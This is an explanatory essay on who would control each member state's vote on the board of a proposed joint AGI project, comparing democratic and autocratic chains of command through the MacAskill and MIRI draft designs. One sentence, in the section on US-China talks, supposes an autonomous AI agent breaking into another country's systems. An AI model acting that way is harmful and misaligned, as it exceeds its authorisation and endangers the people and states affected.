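# Who controls a member state's vote on the board of a joint AGI project: democracies and autocracies compared

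## What would a seat on a shared AGI board decide?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. A joint AGI project is an effort to build it that several governments fund and oversee together, and none exists yet. Private companies, most of them American or Chinese, build today's most capable systems, and governments have done little together beyond discussing the risks. A few researchers have drafted charters for a joint project or something close to one. The more detailed drafts include a central board where delegates of the member states vote on the main decisions.

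Each seat on the board would belong to a state, whose delegate would vote on instructions from home. A German delegate might answer to a chancellor who needs a coalition partner's consent, while a delegate from an absolute monarchy might answer only to the monarch. One objection to equal seats is that they could give a dictator a personal veto, while Germany's vote would be controlled by many people. The strength of this objection depends partly on what the board would decide and which autocracies would sit on it.

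### A board that would build AGI

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, as the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its signatories would impose a moratorium on everyone else. The proposal set political feasibility aside and now matters mainly as a precursor to later designs. In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed a much more concrete design in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964, in which votes depended on investment. MacAskill presents the note as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong, but it gives enough detail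 to examine who would hold which powers.

Nine countries would found the project, all of them democracies. Five (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) form the Five Eyes intelligence group and already have ways to share secrets. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to the supply of advanced chips, which gives them bargaining power. MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes the United States would refuse to include it, and he leaves Taiwan out to make China more likely to join later. His draft treaty invites China, the European Union and "Chinese Taipei" by name to join as non-founding members.

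Under MacAskill's proposal, the United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would be reserved for all countries "in good standing", with half split equally among them and half allocated by population. To be in good standing, a non-member must verifiably not have tried to train very large models without permission, and must not have attacked members. The remaining 23% would be sold in stages to non-founding governments and companies. Governments would vote in proportion to their equity, while companies would have no votes. Every country with more than 1% of the investment would get a representative on the board of governors.

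Most decisions need a simple majority of the votes, and major decisions need two-thirds. The United States would hold a majority, so it could pass any ordinary motion alone and block any major one. The note gives two versions of the rule for major decisions. The main text also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, while the draft treaty at the end requires only two-thirds of the votes.

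The draft treaty lists these as major:

- which company gets the contract to develop AGI;
- constraints on the "model spec", the document that sets out what the AI should aim at and how it should behave;
- when to deploy a model;
- when to release a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it;
- whether to pass intellectual property to private companies;
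- whether to keep out a would-be member that is willing to pay and to follow the rules;
- whether a non-member is in good standing;
- amendments to the treaty;
- enforcement of the project's agreements.

Some of these decisions would have effects well beyond the project. A country that loses its good standing loses all AI-related trade with the members, so the board could in effect impose sanctions on states that have no seat. No later vote can undo a release of the model's weights, because copies will be everywhere. The model spec bears most directly on personal power. MacAskill gives the example of a constraint that prevents the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. The delegates would vote on that constraint and on any later change to it, each following somebody's instructions.

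Members promise not to train any model above 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in a training run) without the project's approval. The list of major decisions includes neither granting that approval nor changing the threshold, so presumably a simple majority would decide both, which means the United States would. The project's safety policy, however, needs a two-thirds vote. Outside the board, the founders' leaders would also have access to kill switches in the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights.

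An autocracy would join this board by buying a share. Read literally, the treaty requires a major decision to exclude a state rather than to admit one, so a state that pays and accepts the rules joins unless two-thirds of the votes are cast to exclude it. It could then hold a larger share than most of the founders. Eight founding countries share 15%, a little under 2% each on average, and a Gulf monarchy or China could hold more than twice that by buying 5%. It would still lack a founder's say under the stricter version of the rule for major decisions.

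MacAskill prefers a coalition of democracies for several reasons, two of which concern the danger of dictatorship. First, each member would fear the others and so demand checks on the project. Second, few leaders of democracies want to rule as autocrats, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want this than a leader picked at random. The second argument treats a country's seat as its leader's seat, even in democracies. It also applies better to a board of equals than to this one, where one member holds 52% of the vote and so is always the median voter, whatever the other leaders are like. The founders' clause gives the other leaders a say on major decisions, which is a reason to prefer the main text to the draft treaty. MacAskill concedes that nine rich countries are unrepresentative and that the arrangement is unjust to most of the world's population, but he thinks it may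 be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

### A council that would stop it

In the other detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that governments halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, rather than build it together. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long argued that such systems would probably kill everyone, and they accordingly define superintelligence as any AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a level that some existing models already exceed, and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

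Dozens of states might sign, but an Executive Council, "initially" just the United States and China, would govern. The council sets policy, adopts the budget, approves inspections, and appoints and can recall the Director-General, who runs a technical body under it. It acts by consensus, so it can make no new decisions unless both states agree. Either state can also veto the technical body's decisions. Other signatories may attend some sessions and join the debate if the council selects them, but they cannot vote. The council can add members, and Scher and colleagues expect that other states with real leverage over AI might negotiate seats, but decline to name any.

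China, an autocracy, would hold one of the two governing seats, with a veto, from the first day. Under the Intelsat plan, it would be a minority shareholder, if it joined at all. Scher and colleagues justify the two-seat arrangement by the countries' bargaining weight, since no halt can work without both, and add that a small council can amend the rules quickly.

Either country can also veto individual training runs in the monitored range, because inspectors from both must be physically present and approve each run in writing. A veto on the council can weaken the halt as well as preserve it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a fixed limit on computation would allow more capable systems every year, so somebody would have to keep lowering it. The Director-General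 may lower it in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, so one member could let it lapse. The draft's limits on research should slow algorithmic progress, though nobody knows by how much.

Scher and colleagues grant that a repressive government could abuse chip tracking and the monitoring of researchers, but they argue that on the present course "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control a superintelligence, and that a halt avoids this. The reply has some force. If one person controlled each of the two council seats, the group holding vetoes would be about as small, but its vetoes would be over a ban, and superintelligence would not exist yet. The concern is harder to answer once the halt ends. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored AI development project among the possible conditions for lifting it, and the council that had kept the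 ban would presumably have a large say in how that project began.

### Which members count as autocracies

Political scientists who classify regimes for statistical work distinguish democracies from dictatorships mostly by their elections. José Antonio Cheibub, Jennifer Gandhi and James Vreeland's *Democracy and Dictatorship Revisited* (2010) counts a country as a democracy only if it meets four conditions: voters choose the chief executive, directly or through a body they elected; voters elect the legislature; more than one party competes; and power has changed hands under the same electoral rules that brought the incumbent to office. It classifies every other country as a dictatorship. Botswana, for example, held regular competitive elections for decades but failed the last condition because its ruling party had never lost one.

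The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) combines the judgements of thousands of country experts and uses four categories that Anna Lührmann, Marcus Tannenberg and Staffan Lindberg set out in *Regimes of the World* (2018). A closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for the chief executive or the legislature. An electoral autocracy holds such elections, but they are not free and fair. An electoral democracy holds free and fair multiparty elections and has the freedoms of speech and association that make them meaningful. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that effectively constrain the executive.

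The choice of method hardly matters for the two draft designs, because MacAskill's nine founders are democracies and China is an autocracy on either test. But both tests mainly concern how rulers get into office. Only V-Dem's top category reveals much about who can stop them once they are there. No category determines who may instruct a delegate at an international meeting, so a democracy can leave that to one person even where an autocracy requires a committee.

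### Where governments stand in late 2026

None of the official initiatives of autumn 2026 would create a joint AGI project. The most ambitious is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched on 21 September. In this non-binding call, they ask companies for mandatory testing and independent evaluation, and they ask United Nations members to explore a new institution that could set standards, help with verification and bring governments together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). It would therefore be a watchdog with members, and presumably a board, but it would not build anything.

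The signatories include leaders of both democracies and autocracies. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) names the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Spain and South Africa, along with those of Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Türkiye and Kazakhstan, four countries that V-Dem has classed as autocracies. The leaders of the United States, China and Britain were not among the signatories at the launch. The office of the President of the Republic of Finland, in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), counted 22 leaders from 20 countries. There are two more leaders than countries because the president of the European Commission represents no single country and Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

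The next day Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government opposed any effort to put AI under a "globalist scheme", according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). That rules out American support for a UN body for now. It leaves some room for a club that Washington controls, which is how MacAskill presents his plan to Americans, but nothing suggests that the White House is considering one.

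The administration has gone a little further with China. After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting serious incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, as Berkowitz (2026) explained in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, so the title does not mean that the talks are specifically about superintelligence. Nobody had settled which incidents would count. Experts who spoke to VOA, the U.S. government's international broadcaster, thought the two sides might agree on how to notify each other of incidents, such as an autonomous agent breaking into systems in the other country. They did not expect technological cooperation or a comprehensive governance scheme.

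The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump repeated that he opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). A day later, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two had agreed on one point of substance: humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). This is Bessent's account of a conversation. Xi's remarks, as reported by Xinhua and relayed by Rediff, are vaguer and refer to keeping AI "under human control".

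A two-member council like the one Scher and colleagues describe is therefore a long way off, although the United States and China are at least talking. The Shenzhen meeting also showed how personal such diplomacy can get. Trump told Xi that there will never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Three days earlier, his own Commerce Department had issued new limits on remote access to advanced chips. The Chinese foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the limits, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) noted. The Straits Times attributed the curbs to divisions within the administration. On that reading, more than one person was deciding US policy on AI, even under a president who likes to deal leader to leader.

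### Who stands behind the delegate

Political scientists use two terms from economics to describe delegation: a principal gives a task to an agent, who acts on the principal's behalf. In *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations*, Darren Hawkins, David Lake, Daniel Nielson and Michael Tierney (2006) treat delegation as a conditional grant of authority, and they count as principals only those who can both grant the authority and take it back. For a seat on an AGI board, the principal is therefore whoever can instruct, overrule or replace the delegate. An adviser, a chip company or an allied government may have great influence over the delegate, but none of them is a principal, because none can recall the delegate.

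An agent may have more than one principal, meaning more than one party that it acts for. Nielson and Tierney (2003), in *Delegation to International Organizations*, distinguish two ways this can happen. Suppose two families share a nanny. If they hire her under one contract and must agree before giving her instructions, they are a collective principal. When they disagree, she gets no new instructions and carries on as before. If each family has its own contract with her, they are multiple principals. One may tell her to take the children to the park while the other tells her to keep them in, which can leave her unable to satisfy both or let her play one family off against the other.

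A coalition cabinet is a collective principal, and so is a politburo whose members actually have to agree. A president who instructs the delegate and a legislature that controls the delegate's budget are closer to multiple principals, provided the legislature has enough control to punish the delegate. A country can have both arrangements, with a cabinet that must agree internally and a parliament that has separate control over the delegate. The delegates together are in turn the collective principal of whoever runs the project.

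A seat has a veto if the voting rule lets its vote alone stop a decision. That veto is personal only if one person controls the seat's vote and nobody in the member state can overrule that person.

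## Who can instruct or overrule a democracy's delegate?

Who can instruct or overrule a democracy's delegate depends less on the constitution than on the law under which the country takes part in a given body. Congress leaves every American vote at the United Nations to the President, but it prescribes many American votes at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in advance and must approve new money for them. Germany and Denmark go further for some votes in Europe by requiring the minister to go to parliament before voting.

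### The United States

The UN Participation Act of 1945, now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, requires American representatives to follow the President's instructions "at all times" and to cast "any and all votes" accordingly. The Secretary of State normally passes on the instructions, but the President can send them another way. Under the Act, Congress receives at least one report a year on the UN's activities but has no part in the voting. The President can dismiss the chief representative, who sits on the Security Council, at any time.

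The chain of command is short. Voters elect a President, who instructs the delegate through the Secretary of State. The Senate confirms the delegate but has no part in instructing them afterwards. The President can order a yes or no vote, including a veto in the Security Council, with a phone call to New York.

Congress used nearly the same words for the International Atomic Energy Agency, the body to which Støre compared his proposed AI institution. Under the U.S. Code, American delegates there also vote as the President instructs. If the Senate formally refuses its consent to an amendment of the agency's founding statute, the authority that Congress granted for American participation ends. Such a refusal could take the United States out of the agency, but it could not change how American delegates vote there.

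At the World Bank and the IMF, by contrast, Congress has used its control of funding to set rules for American votes. The United States is the largest shareholder, or one of the largest, in the World Bank and four regional development banks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Multilateral Development Banks*, and only Congress can provide the money to maintain those shares. Under the Bretton Woods Agreements Act of 1945, the executive needs a further law before it can buy more World Bank shares, agree to a change in the American quota at the IMF (the contribution on which a member's votes mostly depend), or accept amendments to either institution's charter. Later laws cover votes on individual loans. One requires American directors to oppose loans to governments that commit gross violations of human rights, unless the money serves basic human needs. Another, from 1989, forbids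 them to vote for a project with significant environmental effects unless the board has had an environmental assessment for at least 120 days.

Kristina Daugirdas's *Congress Underestimated* (2013) uses the history of congressional oversight of the World Bank to test the common charge that international organisations push national legislatures aside. It concludes that Congress could oversee the bank effectively. Congress's power was even clearer at the IMF, whose governors approved a reform in December 2010 that would double members' quotas and shift votes towards emerging economies. The Obama administration had negotiated the reform and wanted it, but it included a charter amendment that needed 85% of the votes. The United States held about 17%, so the amendment could not take effect without American consent, which Congress did not authorise until December 2015. By not passing a law, Congress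 in effect used the American veto against the President's wishes for five years.

Forcing a yes is much harder. Congress would have to pass a statute ordering the vote, which the President could veto, and Presidents dispute that Congress may give such orders. In 2009 Barack Obama signed a law that directed the executive to take certain positions in international financial institutions, but announced that he would not treat those provisions as limiting his diplomacy. In response, the House voted almost unanimously within weeks to tie funding to compliance. A no vote ordered by Congress also matters less at the World Bank than it would on a board with vetoes. The United States has only about a sixth of the votes there, and ordinary loans need a simple majority, so a loan can be approved even if the US director obeys Congress and votes no.

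MacAskill's project would presumably push the United States towards the World Bank model, because the government would hold 52% of a very expensive venture and need a lot of money from Congress, which could attach conditions. The two-member council proposed by Scher and colleagues would need less money. Monitoring and inspections would have a budget, but a President could refuse to vote for a stricter limit without any funding, so Congress would have little to withhold in response.

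### Germany and Denmark

The European Stability Mechanism (ESM) is a fund through which euro-area countries lend to members in financial trouble. Their finance ministers sit on its board of governors, and the most important decisions need unanimity. Germany's ESM Financing Act of 2012 covers votes that affect the Bundestag's overall responsibility for the budget, such as a decision to lend to a country or to raise the fund's capital. On these votes, the German representative must vote no unless the full Bundestag has approved. The representative cannot abstain instead, because the fund's treaty lets a unanimous decision pass when a member abstains.

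Parliamentary approval can be quick when politicians want it to be. Euro-area finance ministers agreed on a third loan programme for Greece on 14 August 2015, and the Bundestag interrupted its summer recess to approve it on 19 August. The act also lets a small group, elected by the Bundestag from its budget committee, decide in confidence when the fund wants to buy government bonds on the open market, because advance notice would move prices. An AGI project would presumably need a similar provision, since its members would not want to debate the security of the model weights in public.

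Under the act, a minister cannot vote yes alone but can still vote no alone. The Bundestag's approval permits a yes vote without requiring one, so a government that has changed its mind can still block the loan. This gap matters for the objection that began this inquiry, because a veto is a no vote. The rest of the political system restrains a German chancellor who wants to use a veto. The finance minister often belongs to another party, the coalition can break up, and the Bundestag can replace the chancellor by electing a successor. The constitution requires a wait of only 48 hours between the motion and that vote, but agreeing on a successor takes time. A chancellor could probably block one decision against parliament's wishes, but would find it hard to keep blocking it for months.

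Germany's ESM act would not apply to a seat on an AGI board. In most international bodies, German delegates follow the government's instructions, and the Bundestag would have to pass a new law to change that. Germany's Constitutional Court has insisted on parliamentary approval for large financial commitments, so the Bundestag might have some control over an expensive project, at least over its funding.

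Denmark's system covers more subjects and binds ministers less formally. Before an important vote in the EU's Council of Ministers, the minister presents a negotiating position to the European Affairs Committee of the Danish parliament, the Folketing. The minister has a mandate unless the committee parties opposing the position together hold a majority of seats in the full chamber. The committee usually meets on the Friday before the Council does. A minister who wants to go beyond the mandate while negotiating has to come back for a new one, at short notice if necessary.

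If parliament says nothing, then, Germany votes no, while a Danish minister can proceed. But a Danish majority can also object to a minister's plan to vote no, and the German act has no equivalent provision. The Danish mandate rests on a 1973 committee report, and the majority cannot sue a minister who ignores it, but it can pass a vote of no confidence. That penalty is serious because most Danish governments have lacked a majority of their own, and a sufficiently united parliament could force a yes or a no within days.

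### Why the seat might be one person's anyway

Most international bodies have no equivalent of the Danish committee or the ESM act. *Why the European Union Strengthens the State* (Moravcsik 1994) makes a plausible case that cooperation between governments generally weakens parliaments. It starts with domestic bargaining, in which the executive wants a policy close to its own ideal. Legislators, parties, other ministers and interest groups can block some policies outright and punish the executive later for others. The policies the executive can pursue without being blocked or punished are its "win-set", and a larger win-set gives it more freedom.

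Moravcsik argues that international cooperation usually enlarges the win-set, because it gives the executive more control over four things:

- **Initiative.** Executives decide what to negotiate and when. They can also decline to negotiate, which kills a proposal as surely as a domestic veto would, but without publicity or formal debate.
- **Institutions.** Parliament typically receives a finished agreement that it can accept or reject but not amend. If it would have accepted any of three versions, the executive gets to pick its favourite. Reopening the deal is costly, since other governments have already agreed to it.
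- **Information.** The people in the room know what the other side offered and what alternatives existed, while everyone else relies on their account.
- **Ideas.** An international agreement gives the executive new arguments for a policy that it might have struggled to defend as its own.

Leaders can also strengthen one another's control at home, which Moravcsik calls an "executive cartel". He thinks leaders usually prefer fewer domestic constraints because they care more about domestic politics than about concessions from other states. Some theorists had stressed instead that a leader may want a difficult parliament in order to extract those concessions. Moravcsik even expects leaders to accept limits on their country's sovereignty in some cases, with nothing in return from other states, if this frees them from opponents at home.

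He tested the theory on four decisions in the history of the European Community: adjustment in the coal and steel industries, the Treaty of Rome, the creation of a common trade policy and the founding of the European Monetary System. He found that the gain in domestic influence was important to the outcome each time. All four concern economic policy in a single organisation, and the Bundestag gained its powers over Germany's vote in the ESM long after he wrote. Older counterexamples come from security policy, where executives are supposed to be strongest. In the 1980s an opposition majority in Denmark's Folketing repeatedly forced a minority government to attach reservations, known as "footnotes", to NATO statements on nuclear missiles.

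Still, Moravcsik's point about information seems likely to hold for an AGI board. Delegates would vote on deployment after seeing safety tests and capability estimates that the members would probably classify. A legislator who had not seen them could hardly tell whether the vote was reasonable, and a rule requiring parliament's approval would help only if parliament or one of its committees had the same evidence. A contributor to Opinio Juris' *AJIL Symposium* (2013), who admired Daugirdas's research, suggested that officials might prefer to work through international bodies precisely because doing so weakens legislative oversight. Daugirdas's example rebuts the claim that oversight suffers in the case of a bank that needs regular contributions and publishes a good deal about its projects, but it is weaker evidence about a secret laboratory.

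### Trump's control in 2026

The United States now fits the argument better than it did when Moravcsik made it. In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. The law let a President remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump claimed none of these and told her that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the restriction violated the separation of powers. It also overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected such officials. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that subordinates who exercise the President's power remain accountable to him, and he to the people, only if he can remove them.

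This changes nothing for the UN ambassador, whom the President could already dismiss at will. But Congress might have wanted to give the American seat on an AGI board to an independent commissioner with a fixed term, or to a bipartisan commission like the FTC, whose members would have been harder for a President to bully. Any such protection would now probably fail in court. The majority left open whether the Federal Reserve is an exception, and it accepted that some offices carry no executive power. But an AGI delegate has little in common with a central banker, and casting the country's vote in a foreign negotiation looks like a clear case of executive power.

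The ruling's reach is disputed. Roberts presented it as a restatement of what had been clear for a century. Gillian Metzger, who teaches administrative law at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that its language was "exceptionally broad" and made no exception for the rules that protect ordinary civil servants. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in her dissent that the majority had given the President "a license to act in defiance of those very laws" that he must execute (quoted in Texas Public Radio, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026).

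Her warning applies to the World Bank model. Suppose Congress forbids the American delegate to approve releasing an AI model's weights before an independent evaluation, and the President orders the delegate to approve it anyway. The statute still binds the delegate, but the President can fire a delegate who obeys it and send someone who will not. Somebody would then have to persuade a court to intervene, and since 1997 the Supreme Court has made it hard for individual members of Congress to sue the executive.

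Trump talks as if two people settled relations between the United States and China. At their third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen, he assured Xi that all would be well while the two of them were in charge (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The remark was a pleasantry made in front of reporters and does not establish what the president's constitutional powers are.

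Bessent's comments the next day are better evidence. He had voiced differences with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over the chip restrictions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he played them down, saying officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions". Officials who disagree can shape policy while the President is undecided or not paying attention, but none can overrule him once he decides. If Congress put an American seat on an AGI board under rules like those for the UN, the President would have almost personal control over any veto attached to that seat.

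### What Congress, courts and elections can still do

The President's control of the vote would be close to personal for a limited time, and opponents would have powers of their own. On 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress, which they will control from January. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) predicts investigations in both. The new Senate can also refuse to confirm nominees, including a delegate whose post requires confirmation. The President cannot veto a refusal, so it takes effect at once. However, this power does not affect a delegate already in place, and Presidents often bypass the Senate for months by appointing acting officials.

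Congress's power over funding is stronger, but it works on an annual cycle. The government needs twelve appropriations bills each year, and a project that depends on them loses its funds if Congress leaves it out. Trump can veto a bill but cannot appropriate money himself, so Congress can prevail by refusing to act, as it can with the IMF. A President who badly wants the project to go ahead would therefore have to bargain, though one who wants to obstruct it might welcome the loss of funds.

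Changing the rules for the delegate would take a new law, and Trump has promised to become "Mr. Veto". Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The Indian Express's *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) put the Democrats and their allies at 54 Senate seats on 4 November, with two races undecided, and an override would take 67 if every senator voted. Conviction after an impeachment also takes two-thirds of the Senate, which has never convicted a President. Trump's first impeachment took about four and a half months from the opening of the inquiry to his acquittal, and his second took a month from the House's vote to his acquittal.

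Investigations need only a majority in one chamber. They can take months, especially if the White House withholds documents, but they can reduce the information advantage that Moravcsik describes. A committee that learned in time how the delegate planned to vote could at least make that vote politically damaging.

Courts can act fast or slowly, depending on what protects the official who sues. When Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, she sued, and about two weeks after the dismissal a district judge issued a preliminary injunction that kept her in office, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The Supreme Court voted five to four to let her stay while the lawsuit continues, on the narrow ground that the administration had not given her a chance to argue her case before dismissing her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).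 Slaughter also won in the district court, but the Supreme Court suspended that order while it considered the case, and she finally lost fifteen months after her dismissal. An AGI delegate would be in Slaughter's position or a worse one, because the delegate would have no protection from removal to invoke.

US elections follow a fixed schedule. The midterms changed who controls Congress but not the President's authority over delegates. Americans next choose a President in November 2028, and the winner takes office on 20 January 2029. Trump cannot run again, so his control of the seat must end by then. Xi's control has no such limit. A German or Danish parliament could replace the person giving the instructions within days or weeks if it could find a majority.

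Whether any of this is quick enough depends on the vote. If a President blocks the admission of a new member, his successor can admit it after a delay of up to a few years. If he orders a vote to release a model's weights, his successor cannot undo the release, so only a rule in force before the vote would help. Some vetoes do damage within weeks. On the council that Scher and colleagues propose, a President could let an emergency cut in the training limit lapse after thirty days, which is less time than any impeachment has taken.

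## Who can instruct or overrule an autocracy's delegate?

An autocracy's delegate may take orders from one man, a committee or a royal family, and the country's constitution is often a poor guide to which. *How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) notes that Saudi Arabia makes policy quite differently from China, and that both differ from Argentina under the generals from 1976 to 1983. In a personalist regime, one ruler controls appointments and policy, and no party or army can restrain him, so he would personally control the country's veto on an AGI board. In a party regime, the ruling party's leadership chooses policy and can restrain or replace the leader, so the veto would belong to a committee. A country can also change from one type of regime to the other without changing its constitution.

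### Machines, juntas, bosses and strongmen

The political scientist Jessica Weeks sorts autocracies by whether other members of the regime can punish the leader and whether civilians or soldiers run the regime.

| | Insiders can punish the leader | Nobody can punish the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians | Machine | Boss |
| Soldiers | Junta | Strongman |

Stalin was a boss, but the Soviet Union after him was a machine. Argentina under its generals was a junta, while Idi Amin, an army officer who ruled Uganda alone, was a strongman. Jessica Weeks of the University of Wisconsin–Madison gives Saddam Hussein and Mao as examples of unchecked rulers, so communist parties have produced both machines and bosses.

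Weeks (2012), in *Strongmen and Straw Men*, tested whether the types behave differently abroad. Her data show, for each pair of states in each year from 1946 to 1999, whether one started a militarised dispute by threatening, displaying or using force against the other. She classified the regimes from country experts' answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether high office depended on the leader's favour and whether the politburo was a rubber stamp. Machines were no more likely than democracies to start disputes. Juntas, bosses and strongmen were all more likely to do so than machines.

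Weeks explains the difference partly by who can punish the leader. Party officials stand to lose from a failed war and tend to be sceptical of force, whereas military officers are trained to use it and are more likely to think it necessary. Bosses and strongmen face no group that can punish them, and she argues that men who reach those positions are also unusually willing to use violence. The statistics cannot fully separate these causes from others. Hostile neighbours, for instance, might both help a ruler to centralise power and draw his country into conflicts.

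If Weeks is right, a party leadership can restrain its leader abroad, so one man would not necessarily control China's or Vietnam's seat. But the leadership may be less likely to intervene over a vote in a closed meeting, which may not be visible or expensive the way a military dispute is.

### How personal a regime is

Weeks's categories put each regime on one side of a line, whereas Geddes and colleagues measure how far one man has taken control. For every autocracy and every year from 1946 to 2010, they recorded whether the ruler:

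- personally controls the security services;
- has created a guard or paramilitary force that answers to him;
- promotes officers for loyalty or shared background over merit;
- imprisons or kills officers without a fair trial;
- gives high office to people personally loyal to him;
- has created a new party to support himself;
- chooses the members of the ruling party's executive committee;
- faces a committee that merely approves his decisions, or no committee at all.

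Geddes and colleagues combine the answers using a statistical model of the kind that examiners use to score tests. The model assumes that each regime has an unobserved level of personalism, θ, and that the probability of a "yes" to question *i* is 1 / (1 + e^(−aᵢ(θ − bᵢ))). The value of *b* is high for things that only a very dominant ruler manages to do, and *a* is high for questions that separate dominant rulers from weak ones well. The researchers estimate the values that best fit all the answers, then rescale θ to run from 0 to 1.

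A regime's score can therefore change while the same party, or even the same man, stays in power. China's was high under Mao and fell after his death. Geddes and colleagues attribute such changes to bargaining between the ruler and the people who took power with him. A disciplined group can threaten to remove him together, but if the group is divided, he can win over one faction at a time. Each concession he wins makes the next easier to get, because control of the secret police, for example, lets him find out who is plotting against him.

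*The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule* (Wright 2021) uses a wider set of data to separate personalism from party dominance and military rule. All three dimensions vary over time, and none tracks the usual measures of democracy, so V-Dem's categories cannot substitute for them.

### Whose support a ruler needs

Even a dominant ruler needs people to run the army, the police and the treasury. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and colleagues built a general theory on this in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). In their theory, the selectorate, of size S, is everyone with some formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a democracy W may be close to half the voters, while in an autocracy it may be a few hundred generals, officials and relatives.

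The size of the coalition affects how a leader buys support. A leader with $1 billion to spend could give 500 supporters $2 million each, but 50 million supporters would get only $20 each. A leader who needs that many people does better to spend the money on something they can all use, such as roads or clean air. According to the theory, leaders therefore reward small coalitions with private benefits and large ones with public goods.

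It also explains why members of a small coalition stay loyal. If they help a challenger take over, he may later choose other supporters. If he picks at random from the selectorate, each member has a W/S chance of a place in the new coalition. In a country with rigged elections, a coalition of 500 and a selectorate of five million, that chance is one in ten thousand, so defecting is very risky. In a monarchy with the same size of coalition but a selectorate of only 5,000 relatives and notables, it is one in ten. The king has to treat his supporters better because they have less to fear from a change of ruler.

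A ruler who depends on a small coalition will probably want an AGI board to provide benefits he can hand out at home, such as supply contracts or early access to models. He will probably care less about safety, because preventing an accident benefits everyone, not just his supporters. How much less is unclear, since an accident could kill his supporters too.

The theory's logic is stronger than its statistical support. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues estimated W from general ratings of political institutions, which are a poor guide to who matters inside a politburo or a royal court. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone reanalysed the regressions in 2008 and found that most of the effects of coalition size disappeared after controlling properly for democracy. The theory also covers everyone the ruler must keep content, including many people who are not the delegate's principals, such as a general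 the ruler has to pay.

### China's chain of command

*The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (official English text, China Daily, 2023) puts Chinese missions to international organisations under the overall leadership of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, so a delegate to an AGI board would probably get written instructions from the ministry. The State Council, China's cabinet, manages foreign affairs and concludes agreements. The National People's Congress or its standing committee ratifies important treaties and can withdraw from them. One of the two would presumably have to approve Chinese membership of a joint project, but the full Congress has never voted down a proposal from the leadership.

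Two articles of the law put all of these bodies under the Communist Party. Article 5 places foreign relations under the Party's "centralized and overall leadership", and Article 9 assigns policy-making to a "central leading body for foreign affairs". That body, which the law does not name, is the Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs. Wang Yi, who ran the commission's office when the law passed, wrote that the law would strengthen the Party Central Committee's unified leadership over foreign affairs, according to Global Times (2023).

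China's Foreign Relations Law made little difference to who decides. *China's new Foreign Relations Law* (Cheung 2023) explains that the law mostly restates principles Xi had already announced, an approach it calls "change first, legislate second". The Jamestown Foundation's *Characterizing China's Rule of Law* adds that Chinese law cannot restrict arbitrary power at the top. A Chinese delegate therefore could not hope for help from a court, though an American delegate might.

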